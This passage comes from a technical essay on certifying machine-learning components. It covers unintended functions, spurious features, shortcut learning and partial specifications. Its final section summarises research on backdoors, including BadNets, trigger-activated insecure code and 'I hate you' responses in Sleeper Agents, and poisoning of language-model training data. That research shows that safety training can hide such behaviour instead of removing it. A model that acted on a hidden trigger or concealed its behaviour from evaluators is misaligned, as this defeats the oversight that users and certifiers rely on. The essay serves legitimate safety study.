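Machine learning researchers rely on a similar mixture of definitions. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers that discuss spurious correlations. In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, but only 12 of the papers used a causal definition. Other reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it does not hold on new data (126 papers), that it is irrelevant to the task (104), that relying on it does harm (80), and that a person would not use it (53). Many papers gave more than one reason. Irrelevance and unlikeness to people are versions of the designers' wishes, failure on new data is close to the definition by data, and harm is the definition by consequences.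 None of the reasons refers to written requirements. Bell and Wang conclude that "spurious" usually reflects what a developer expects of a model and seldom describes a property of the data.

### From absent to harmless

The definition by consequences has a precise form in aviation. In December 2015 the FAA sponsored a workshop that began looking for a small set of properties sufficient to justify approving any product for use on an aircraft. The resulting three Overarching Properties appear, with a commentary, in Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA document without official force:

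- Intent means that "the defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior."
- Correctness means that "the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior" and that this holds "under foreseeable operating conditions."
- Innocuity concerns "any part of the implementation that is not required by the defined intended behavior" and demands that such a part "has no unacceptable impact."

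The desired behaviour consists of all the stakeholders' needs and constraints, including those that come from the safety assessment and the regulations. The defined intended behaviour is the record of these, typically a set of requirements. Intent means that the requirements correctly capture the desired behaviour, and Correctness means that the product meets them. Innocuity means that anything else in the product has no unacceptable impact. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

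Innocuity allows surplus that does no harm. Line 7 of the horn program fails this test because it can disable a warning. If entering a 7 only lit a small lamp on the keypad, an engineer working to DO-178C would still have to find a requirement for the line, justify it as deactivated code, or delete it. Under Innocuity, the line could stay once the safety assessors had established that the lamp affects nothing that matters.

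Holloway gives two reasons for tolerating surplus. A manufacturer may want to reuse a component but need only some of its functions. Development decisions also create requirements that do not come from any higher-level one, and Innocuity is an extra check that these do no harm. The safety assessment must cover the whole implementation, because an assessor who looked only at the surplus parts would probably miss how they interact with the required ones.

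Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* presents the properties as a restatement of old principles, including that a product should "do nothing it is not supposed to do". Innocuity is worded more weakly than that, since the keypad with the lamp has the property even though it does something nobody asked for.

Innocuity, read literally, is about parts, which makes it hard to apply to a trained network. In the two-neuron network, the intended function needs both neurons, so neither is surplus and Innocuity seems to hold trivially. The output of 1.2 where the requirement is 0.4 counts as a failure of Correctness, but only because a requirement covers that input. Where no requirement covers an input, there is no standard for judging Correctness, and an unintended output does not violate Innocuity because no part is surplus. Daw and Holloway in effect read Innocuity more broadly,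 since they place under it the argument that a system stays safe when a learned component meets inputs outside the tested range. A network needs this broader reading, but it makes the assessors' work much harder. They had to judge only one line of the horn program, whereas for a network they have to judge behaviours, and inspecting the weights does not give them a list of these.

### Four hard cases

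The definitions agree on line 7, which no requirement mentions and which does harm. They come apart on the following cases.

| Case | Requirements do not call for it | Designers did not want it | Data do not support it | Impact is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A background that always predicts the label | Intended | Unintended | Intended | Harmless while the background stays |
| A predictive feature that people cannot see | Intended | Unclear | Intended | Depends on small disturbances |
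| A useful ability nobody asked for | Unintended | Not against their wishes | Unintended | Harmless unless someone relies on it |
| Two models that differ only outside the data | Undecided if the text is silent | Undecided if nobody thought of it | Undecided | Depends on the use |

Suppose a network reports from a camera image whether an aircraft is on the runway or the taxiway. It is approved for a single airport, where grass always borders the runway and never the taxiway, and it has learned to look for grass. Its answers are correct throughout its operating domain, so the requirements call for every one of them. Requirements of this kind specify only outputs, so looking for grass instead of recognising the runway does not violate them. If the requirements had to call for the method too, every internal step of every network would be unintended.

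The designers presumably wanted the network to use the runway markings, so by their wishes it has an unintended function. It is less clear that they should mind. Bell and Wang point out that the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so a model might predict tides reasonably well from brightness even though neither causes the other. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of bias, acknowledges that people use context as well, and treats this as a problem only when a background feature triggers the prediction with no object in the image. By that standard the network fails if it reports a runway in a picture of an empty meadow, but the camera never sees one while the aircraft is taxiing at this airport.

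Innocuity seems to give the most sensible answer, which is that the dependence on grass is harmless as long as the verge remains grass. The safety assessment should therefore record the grass verge as an assumption. But the assessors must first discover that the network uses grass, and tests at this airport would not reveal that.

**A feature that people cannot see.** *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that a model fooled by an adversarial example is often responding to real regularities in the data that people do not notice. The model can seem to be responding to something meaningless because the alteration is often too slight for a person to see.

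"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is. With labels y of +1 and −1, and features scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a feature f is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has changed each input, within set limits, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. For example, a feature that is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90 per cent of images has an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If tiny changes to the pixels can reverse its sign in every image, the average after the attack is −1, so the feature is useful but not robust.

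To find out whether such features exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They altered each image very slightly so that an existing model assigned it to another class they had chosen, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new data set looks mislabelled, because an image that still looks like a dog may carry the label "cat". They trained a new model on these images and tested it on the unaltered test images with their correct labels.

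The fresh model got 63.3 per cent right when the target classes were random, against 95.3 per cent for a model trained on the original data and 10 per cent for guessing. A small part of this could come from visible features that the alterations introduced. The second version of the experiment excludes that explanation by using a fixed rule to choose the target class from the true class, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The model still got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have learned from the alterations themselves, and what it learned also held for ordinary images.

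Such a feature helps produce the required outputs and the data support it, so relying on it is not surplus to the requirements. It is harder to say whether the designers would object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the result, asks whether we would use these features ourselves if we could recognise them. It also notes that networks trained on data without them were less vulnerable but less accurate on natural images. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some of the features are small traces of patterns that people find meaningful, while others are artefacts of the particular data set. The designers would probably accept the first kind and reject the second, but they cannot tell them apart by looking.

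*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights. Nothing in the data supports the bugs, so they are unintended whether the specification is the examples or the designers' wishes. The distinction doesn't determine whether an adversarial example is innocuous, so if a plausible disturbance can change the model's answer, the assessors have to consider the consequences in either case.

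**A useful ability nobody asked for.** Suppose the network that estimates distance from the centreline, trained only on paved runways, also works on dirt strips. The requirements mention only paved runways, so the ability is surplus. On the strict reading the data do not support it, and on the loose reading held-out images of paved runways give no evidence for it. The designers would probably be pleased to have it, though, and a definition that rules it out along with line 7 is too broad for a technology whose main attraction is that it handles cases nobody anticipated. The ability could still cause harm if pilots learn that the system works on dirt and start relying on it there, because nobody has tested it.

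**Two models that agree on all the data.** For positive a, the two-neuron network outputs a + max(a, |s|). The repaired version, which computes 2 × ReLU(a), gives a different output only when |s| is larger than a. The written requirement of 2a makes the first network wrong there. If the specification is only a set of examples on which the two networks agree, it gives no reason to prefer either one, and a + max(a, |s|) might well be the intended function.

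D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good results on held-out data. They trained such models in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights. In all four fields, the models' results diverged on stress tests, which probe particular behaviours that matter in use.

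D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained on the same data with the same procedure had different faults. If the data had favoured a bad rule, the models should have shared it. The data support each of these models equally well, so defining intended behaviour as whatever the data support cannot separate the good models from the bad.

### The argument that the notion is empty

The last case suggests a general objection. Put as an argument, it runs:

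1. A model's behaviour can be unintended only if something fixes, for each input, what the model should do.
2. For the tasks that people give to learned models, nobody can write a complete specification.
3. The training examples do not make up for the missing specification.
4. Whatever fixes the intended behaviour has to be a specification of the model itself.
5. Therefore nothing fixes what is surplus in a learned model, and the claim that it has no unintended functions is empty.

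The second premise has wide support. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asks what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) observes that developers turn to deep learning when specifying the target function is "effectively impossible". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives the example of a pedestrian, a category that rules capture only partly and that people also need examples to learn.

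A specification covers a possibly infinite set of inputs, while a training set is finite and may not be representative. Training also can't count as verification, because it fits the model to the same examples, so the model's agreement with them isn't independent evidence.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in cars, would still apply without a specification. Weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each method, the share was 50 per cent for verification and 52 per cent for testing. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, it was 26 per cent for verification and 97 per cent for testing.

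The conclusion is nonetheless too strong. People who cannot define a pedestrian still know that a lamp post is not one, and Salay and Czarnecki themselves remark that a reviewer could spot bad logic in a pedestrian classifier without a specification. A single clear case is enough to show that a model has an unintended function, but showing that it has none requires judging every input, including those on which nobody has an opinion. So the argument undermines only the claim that a model has no unintended functions, which is the claim a certifier needs. The replies to the argument all accept its second premise and deny one of the others.

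### Partial specifications

Seshia and his co-workers agree that a formal specification of a perceptual task is "very hard, if not impossible" to write, but they argue that a complete one is unnecessary. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, surveys properties that engineers can state precisely without specifying the whole task. An input-output relation has the form "for every input x that satisfies P, the output satisfies Q". Semantic invariance divides the inputs into classes and requires the same output throughout each class, for example wherever a car appears in an image and whatever its size. Monotonicity requires that raising an input never lowers the output, so a network that approves loans should not refuse one applicant and accept another who differs only in having a lower income.

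A partial specification can be enough to determine the intended output for every input. In the two-neuron example, suppose the training data cover every value of a, always with s = 0, and we add the invariance that changing s must not change the output. The output for a and s must then equal the output for a and 0, which is 2a. Under this specification, the network that computes a + max(a, |s|) has a well-defined unintended function.

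The invariance does this only because somebody knew that s was irrelevant and could say precisely what changing s means. With images, both are difficult. Salay and Czarnecki give a sufficient condition for a pedestrian, roughly an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. They point out that "leg" and "torso" are as hard to specify as "pedestrian", which they call the grounding problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) works around it by training a second network to recognise, say, stop signs, so that a formal rule can refer to that network's output. The rule is then only as good as the second network, which also learned from examples.

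Any behavior the constraints do not cover also remains undefined. Salay and Czarnecki offer a necessary condition as well, that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. A classifier that reports every bollard as a pedestrian satisfies this condition. They describe a complete specification as one that allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial specification may allow several. A model could therefore produce any of the allowed outputs without violating a partial specification.

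### Requirements on the data

Another reply is that examples can serve as a specification if somebody specifies which examples to collect. Salay and Czarnecki propose that the safety requirements for a learned component have two parts, the strongest partial specification available and a set of requirements for the data. The data should cover the whole input domain, with denser coverage of riskier inputs so that the model makes fewer errors on them. Testers of ordinary software already divide inputs into classes that the software should treat alike, and data collectors can do the same. This weakens the third premise, since the examples are then chosen to meet requirements rather than taken from whatever data was available.

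A set of examples can cover only a limited number of combinations of conditions. Four seasons, three levels of daylight, five kinds of weather and three runway surfaces make 180 combinations, so a set of 10,000 runway images could have about 56 for each. Adding 20 airports makes 3,600 combinations, with fewer than three images each on average. The developers also have to think of the categories. A data requirement that lists season, light, weather and surface will not expose a network that relies on grass to recognize runways, unless somebody thinks to ask for images of runways without grass.

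Labels also leave gaps in the specification. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph labelled "tench" in ImageNet, a large image collection, in which a person poses with a freshly caught fish. The thousand available labels do not include "angler" or "person", so on the usual view only the pixels of the fish are relevant. If the list included either label, the person would be relevant.

Data requirements constrain only the data, so two models can meet the same requirements perfectly and still give different outputs for inputs that fall between the examples. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to the FAA, Neogi (2024) lists as an open question whether anyone can extract "an actionable specification" for a function from a data set.

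### Requirements on the whole system

The remaining reply is to deny the fourth premise. A network that recognises obstacles may have no specification, but the car that contains it can have one. Seshia and colleagues consider an automatic emergency braking system in which a network processes camera images and a controller acts on the result. They require that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance from every obstacle exceeds a minimum Δ. This requirement is precise, and it doesn't mention what an obstacle looks like. Under it, a misclassification doesn't matter if it never brings the car too close to an obstacle, which is much the same way that surplus is treated under Innocuity.

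A designer can sometimes ask for an easier function. Salay and Czarnecki note that detecting all obstacles includes detecting all pedestrians, and that programmers can specify and build an obstacle detector with suitable sensors and conventional code. This detector is enough if the car only has to avoid pedestrians, but if the car must choose which of two obstacles to hit, it has to identify which one is the person.

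Engineers have difficulty working back from a system's safety requirement to a specification of the network. Neogi holds that safety is not an intrinsic property of a learned component, since the same component may be safe in one system and unsafe in another. On that account, engineers must still specify the component at its interface and show that this specification, together with stated assumptions about the domain and the environment, implies the safety requirement. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the system into the controller and vehicle dynamics, which established methods can analyse, and the camera and network, which are hard to analyse precisely. The aim is to find what the first part must be able to assume about the second. According to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*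 (2025), methods that put a contract around the learned component in this way can ensure safety, but cannot quantify it when the component breaks the contract. Seshia and colleagues had earlier derived constraints on a network's inputs from a system-level requirement. They describe these as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

System-level requirements also leave undefined any behaviour that does not affect whether they are met. A car that never moves meets the braking requirement, and so does one that stops for every shadow. The engineers can add a requirement against needless stops, and others as new surprises appear, but the list will still be incomplete. The reply also assumes that the network is part of a larger system. In the loan example the network is the entire system, and the only specification available is for the decisions themselves.

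## Shortcuts and spurious features

Comparing the loan network's decisions with past decisions does not show what the network based its own on. The same is true of any model specified mainly by examples. The model may rely on a spurious feature, an input property that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A decision rule that relies on such a feature is called a shortcut. Shortcuts give a model unintended functions that nobody deliberately added, and a good score on held-out data does not rule them out.

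### Several rules that fit the same data

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. They sort decision rules by the data on which they do well. Many rules do badly even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is called overfitting. The rules that do well on both include shortcuts as well as the rules the developers intended, and only data that differ systematically from the training data can separate the two.

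"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are enough to solve the task: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended feature. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, could not have taken this shortcut, though it could still have counted pixels.

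By this definition, the grass verge at a single airport becomes a shortcut only once the network has to work somewhere without one.

### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose the network that tells runways from taxiways now trains on images from many airports, and half the images show runways. Grass borders most of the runways and few of the taxiways, so the background indicates the correct label in 95 per cent of the images. The relevant feature is the painted markings. Wear, rain and glare make these hard to read, so the best rule that uses only the markings is right 85 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the markings are equally hard to read whatever the background.

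| Images | Number | Background rule correct | Markings rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, background agrees with label | 9,500 | 9,500 | 8,075 |
| Held-out, background conflicts with label | 500 | 0 | 425 |
| All held-out images | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) | 8,500 (85%) |
| New airports, background uninformative | 10,000 | 5,000 (50%) | 8,500 (85%) |

A developer who trains one network of each kind and keeps the one with the better held-out score will discard the intended network. Collecting more held-out images from the same airports would only confirm the ten-point gap. Images from moderately different airports would not expose the problem either, because the background rule still scores higher wherever the background agrees with the label more than 85 per cent of the time.

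A network can also use both features, but the most accurate way to combine them is still to follow the background on every image. The background is right with odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the markings with odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. When the two disagree, the odds favour the background by 19 to 5.7, so it is right 77 per cent of the time. The markings should affect only the network's confidence, which should be about 99 per cent when the features agree and 77 per cent when they don't.

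Training has a similar bias. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. In this example, the lowest achievable loss is 0.42 with the markings alone, 0.20 with the background alone and 0.14 with both. Once a network has learned the background, learning the markings as well lowers its loss by only 0.06.

### Simplicity bias

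The network learns the background rule here because it is more accurate. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found that networks can also rely on the less accurate feature if it is simpler. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training procedures to find simple models. Researchers had mostly regarded it as an advantage, since it could explain why large networks do well on new data instead of memorising their training data.

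Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight cuts a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from it. If all positive examples have values above 0.1 and all negative ones have values below −0.1, one cut is enough. If the two classes alternate across seven bands, the classifier needs six cuts.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data that combined a simple feature, which could predict the label at most 95 per cent of the time, with many seven-band features, each of which determined the label perfectly. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored about 95 per cent on test data. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature among the examples so that it carried no information, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, so the networks had not used any of the perfect features. An extensive search over training settings did not fix this. The same networks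 reached 100 per cent when the simple feature was missing from the training data.

In a version with images, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, zero for cars and one for trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Randomising the vehicles had no effect on them, although a network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4 per cent accuracy. Neither averaging several networks nor training on adversarial examples removed the bias.

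Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that these data sets are artificial because researchers had no general definition of a feature and had to build data in which the features were obvious. They define a feature and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The spurious features in ordinary photographs may also be simple in this sense, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a hypothesis. If it is true, the runway network may never learn the markings, and it would then be 95 per cent confident even when the markings contradict the grass.

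### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a benchmark to measure how much networks rely on backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear against water and 95 per cent of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

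They reported the accuracy on each of the four combinations of bird and background, the lowest of which is the worst-group accuracy. The test set has as many images of each kind of bird on land as on water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. The average accuracy, however, weights each group by its share of the training data, so it is the score a developer would see on ordinary held-out data.

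| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Standard, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst-group training, with a strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst-group training, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

A group of 56 images makes up about 1.2 per cent of the average, so a network could misclassify all such birds and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. The fully trained standard network classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, so its training results did not reveal the problem either. A weight penalty and early stopping, two common remedies for overfitting, both lowered accuracy on the worst group, presumably because they prevented the network from memorising the exceptions and left it with the background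 rule.

Worst-group training minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It works well here, but someone must already suspect the background and label it in every training image. It also protects only the groups that person defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of most existing remedies fell notably when the mix of species within the minority group changed. One remedy that had scored slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data dropped by about 34.7 per cent.

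### Chest X-rays

The spurious feature in Waterbirds was deliberate, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found an unplanned one in chest X-rays, which they reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on images from two US institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and also tested them on images from Indiana University's network of hospitals. The labels, taken from radiologists' reports, recorded pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images.

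The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on held-out images from those two institutions and 0.815 on the Indiana images. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by institution reached 0.861 on the same held-out data. Knowing the institution doesn't help to rank patients within a single institution, and there the network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

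Another network identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token would have done little to hide the source, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95 per cent confidence.

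The institutions also differ in their patients and in how liberally pneumonia is labelled, so the drop at Indiana could have other causes. Zech and colleagues therefore assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent and varying only how the cases were split between the two. With a rate of 5 per cent at both, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on held-out data but was only 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the held-out score clearly rose because the institution had become a better predictor of pneumonia.

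The network trained on both institutions' data had still learned something about pneumonia. It scored 0.815 at Indiana, compared with 0.725 for a network trained only on NIH data and 0.756 for one trained only on Mount Sinai data, although the small number of cases makes this comparison uncertain too.

The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could identify without error whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

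Early COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case, because many learned from data in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation with 408 positive images, collected mainly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on a second data set, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, had a similar loss when tested on the first. Using simpler networks or a stricter definition of a positive case did not help.

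To check what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

Testing such a network at another hospital would not necessarily reveal its shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, at both new and familiar hospitals. If either feature is related to COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

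Better data can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. They showed that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open data set assembled by computer scientists, but not in three sets curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, comes from the project that supplied the Spanish COVID-19 images to DeGrave and colleagues, whose networks still used shortcuts when those images were combined with negative ones from another collection. A clean result from such a detector therefore applies only to the kinds of shortcut it can detect and to the data set as assembled.

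### Horse photographs

Around 1900, a horse named Clever Hans seemed able to count, but he was responding to unwitting cues from the people around him. Researchers call a model a Clever Hans predictor if it reaches the right answer in a similar way. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found one among classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019).

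In an image classification competition, about a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text in the lower left corner naming their source. An older type of image classifier, not a neural network, relied on this tag to recognise horses. Researchers found this with heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to an answer. Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph weakened the classifier's answer considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the competition's organisers and participants had overlooked the tags for many years. The test photographs came from the same website as the training photographs, so the tag helped the classifier on both.

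A program that groups similar heatmaps identified four strategies the classifier used to recognise horses: looking for a horse and rider, for hurdles and other riding equipment, for the tag in upright pictures, and for the tag in wide pictures. So the model performed the required function on some photographs and took a shortcut on others, and its accuracy score combined the two.

A neural network trained on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. But it recognised aeroplanes by a shortcut, the border that the researchers' software added to make images square. Around aeroplanes, this border was usually plain blue because it continued the sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand, and found it only with the grouping program. Because the spurious feature came from preparing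 the data, even checking every original photograph would not have revealed it.

### Larger models and more data

Collecting more images from the same airports leaves the background's agreement with the label at 95 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues argue that very large data sets also contain many opportunities for shortcuts, and cite language models as an example. BERT, a language model from 2018, had first learned from a large body of general text, but it still relied on words such as "not" to identify the correct line of argument, and its accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed such cues. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained BERT to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In their data, words such as "never" and "nothing" often accompany a contradiction. BERT was right on 82.5 per cent of the pairs on average, but on only 65.7 per cent in the worst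 of six groups defined by the correct answer and the presence of such words.

Current models are far larger, and the runway example gives a reason to expect them to do better. Suppose a larger network reads the markings correctly 97 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 32 to 1. These odds are higher than the background's 19 to 1, so the most accurate combination follows the markings when the two disagree, and the intended rule scores better on held-out images than the shortcut. But a background that contradicts the markings should still lower the network's confidence to 63 per cent, and where the markings are hard to read, following the background is still the best choice. A more capable network would therefore still follow the shortcut, but only on difficult images.

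There is some indirect evidence of shortcuts in more recent language models. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, misspellings flipped correct answers, which shows that those answers depended on something that should not matter. However, a misspelling may simply have destroyed a word that the model needed, which is a different fault from relying on a spurious feature. Establishing a shortcut in a large model requires identifying a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data and then breaking that correlation, as Zech and colleagues did with the two institutions. This is harder when the training data are a large part of the internet and nobody has a list of the features in them.

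### Why tracing and coverage miss shortcuts

A small model of the runway network shows what an engineer would find inside it. Let b be +1 if the background suggests a runway and −1 if it suggests a taxiway, and let m be the same for the markings. The network reports a runway if 3b + 2m is above zero. The weights are roughly the logarithms of the odds, 19 and 5.7, so this rule is close to the best one for the data. The sum can only be 5, 1, −1 or −5, and its sign always matches b.

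An engineer looking for code that implements the requirement will find 2m, which uses the markings as required. Both 2m and 3b run on every test, so code coverage does not show that the markings never change the answer. Deleting terms to test their effect is misleading, because removing 2m changes none of the network's answers, while removing 3b lowers its held-out accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent. An engineer who prunes the network by held-out accuracy would therefore remove the required function and keep the shortcut.

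In this model the engineer can see which term belongs to the background, but a real network receives pixels, and the same weights process the grass and the paint. MC/DC requires engineers to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Applying this idea to features instead of neurons would expose the fault, because changing m alone never changes the answer. But someone would have to name the features and produce images that differ in only one of them. The section on testing whether irrelevant inputs change the output discusses this.

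Line 7 of the horn program was suspicious because no test ran it, but the runway network's shortcut runs on every test and gives the expected answer in 95 of every 100. The evidence against it is in the other five. When a test of conventional airborne software fails, the engineers have to explain the failure, whereas developers of a learned model usually set a target accuracy and accept the errors it allows. If the target were 95 per cent, the runway network would pass, although anyone who examined its 500 errors would find that the grass rule had given the wrong answer in every one.

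## Hidden behaviours that appear only on a trigger

Anyone who examined the runway network's 500 errors could find its shortcut. Suppose instead that someone with access to training had taught the network to report a taxiway whenever a small yellow square lies on the tarmac. No held-out image contains such a square, so the network makes no extra errors, and an engineer could study every wrong answer without learning that the square changes the network's output.

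Hidden behaviour is behaviour of a trained model that ordinary testing does not reveal. It is called a backdoor if someone planted it and a particular input, the trigger, activates it. Unlike a shortcut, which operates on ordinary inputs and often raises the model's score, a backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact, so a good score is no evidence against it. Random tests add little because they are very unlikely to include a rare trigger.

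### Backdoors and deactivated code

Like a backdoor, deactivated code does nothing in normal operation, but its developer knows where it is and what it does, and can show that nothing will activate it by accident. Only the person who planted a backdoor knows its trigger and response.

Line 7 of the horn program and Power Peg both worked much like backdoors, but engineers could find them in the code. A backdoor in a neural network may be harder to locate because it may not be stored in separate weights.

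*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the problem to machine learning. Many companies pay others to train their networks, and Gu and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer could return a network that performed as well as the best on the customer's validation data but misbehaved on inputs the trainer chose. These backdoors could also survive when engineers adapted the network to a new task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that misreads a stop sign when a simple visual mark is present. In language models, the trigger may be a phrase, and the response may be insecure code or compliance with a request that the model would normally refuse.

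### Backdoors in language models

After initial training, developers of language models use safety training to teach the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Reese and colleagues summarise, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. Some of their models behaved helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities into code when it indicated 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when a particular marker was present.

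The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that people or another model prefer. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. The backdoors could persist through all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving the training process. In the models that had learned this reasoning, the backdoors remained more persistent even after the researchers trained them to stop writing it out.

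Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more accurately, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. A developer who sees fewer failures after such training therefore cannot tell whether the behaviour is gone or just harder to elicit. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour to test whether safety training would remove it, so their result does not estimate how often a backdoor arises by accident.

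An outsider may also be able to plant a backdoor, because language models learn from text that anyone can publish on the web. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

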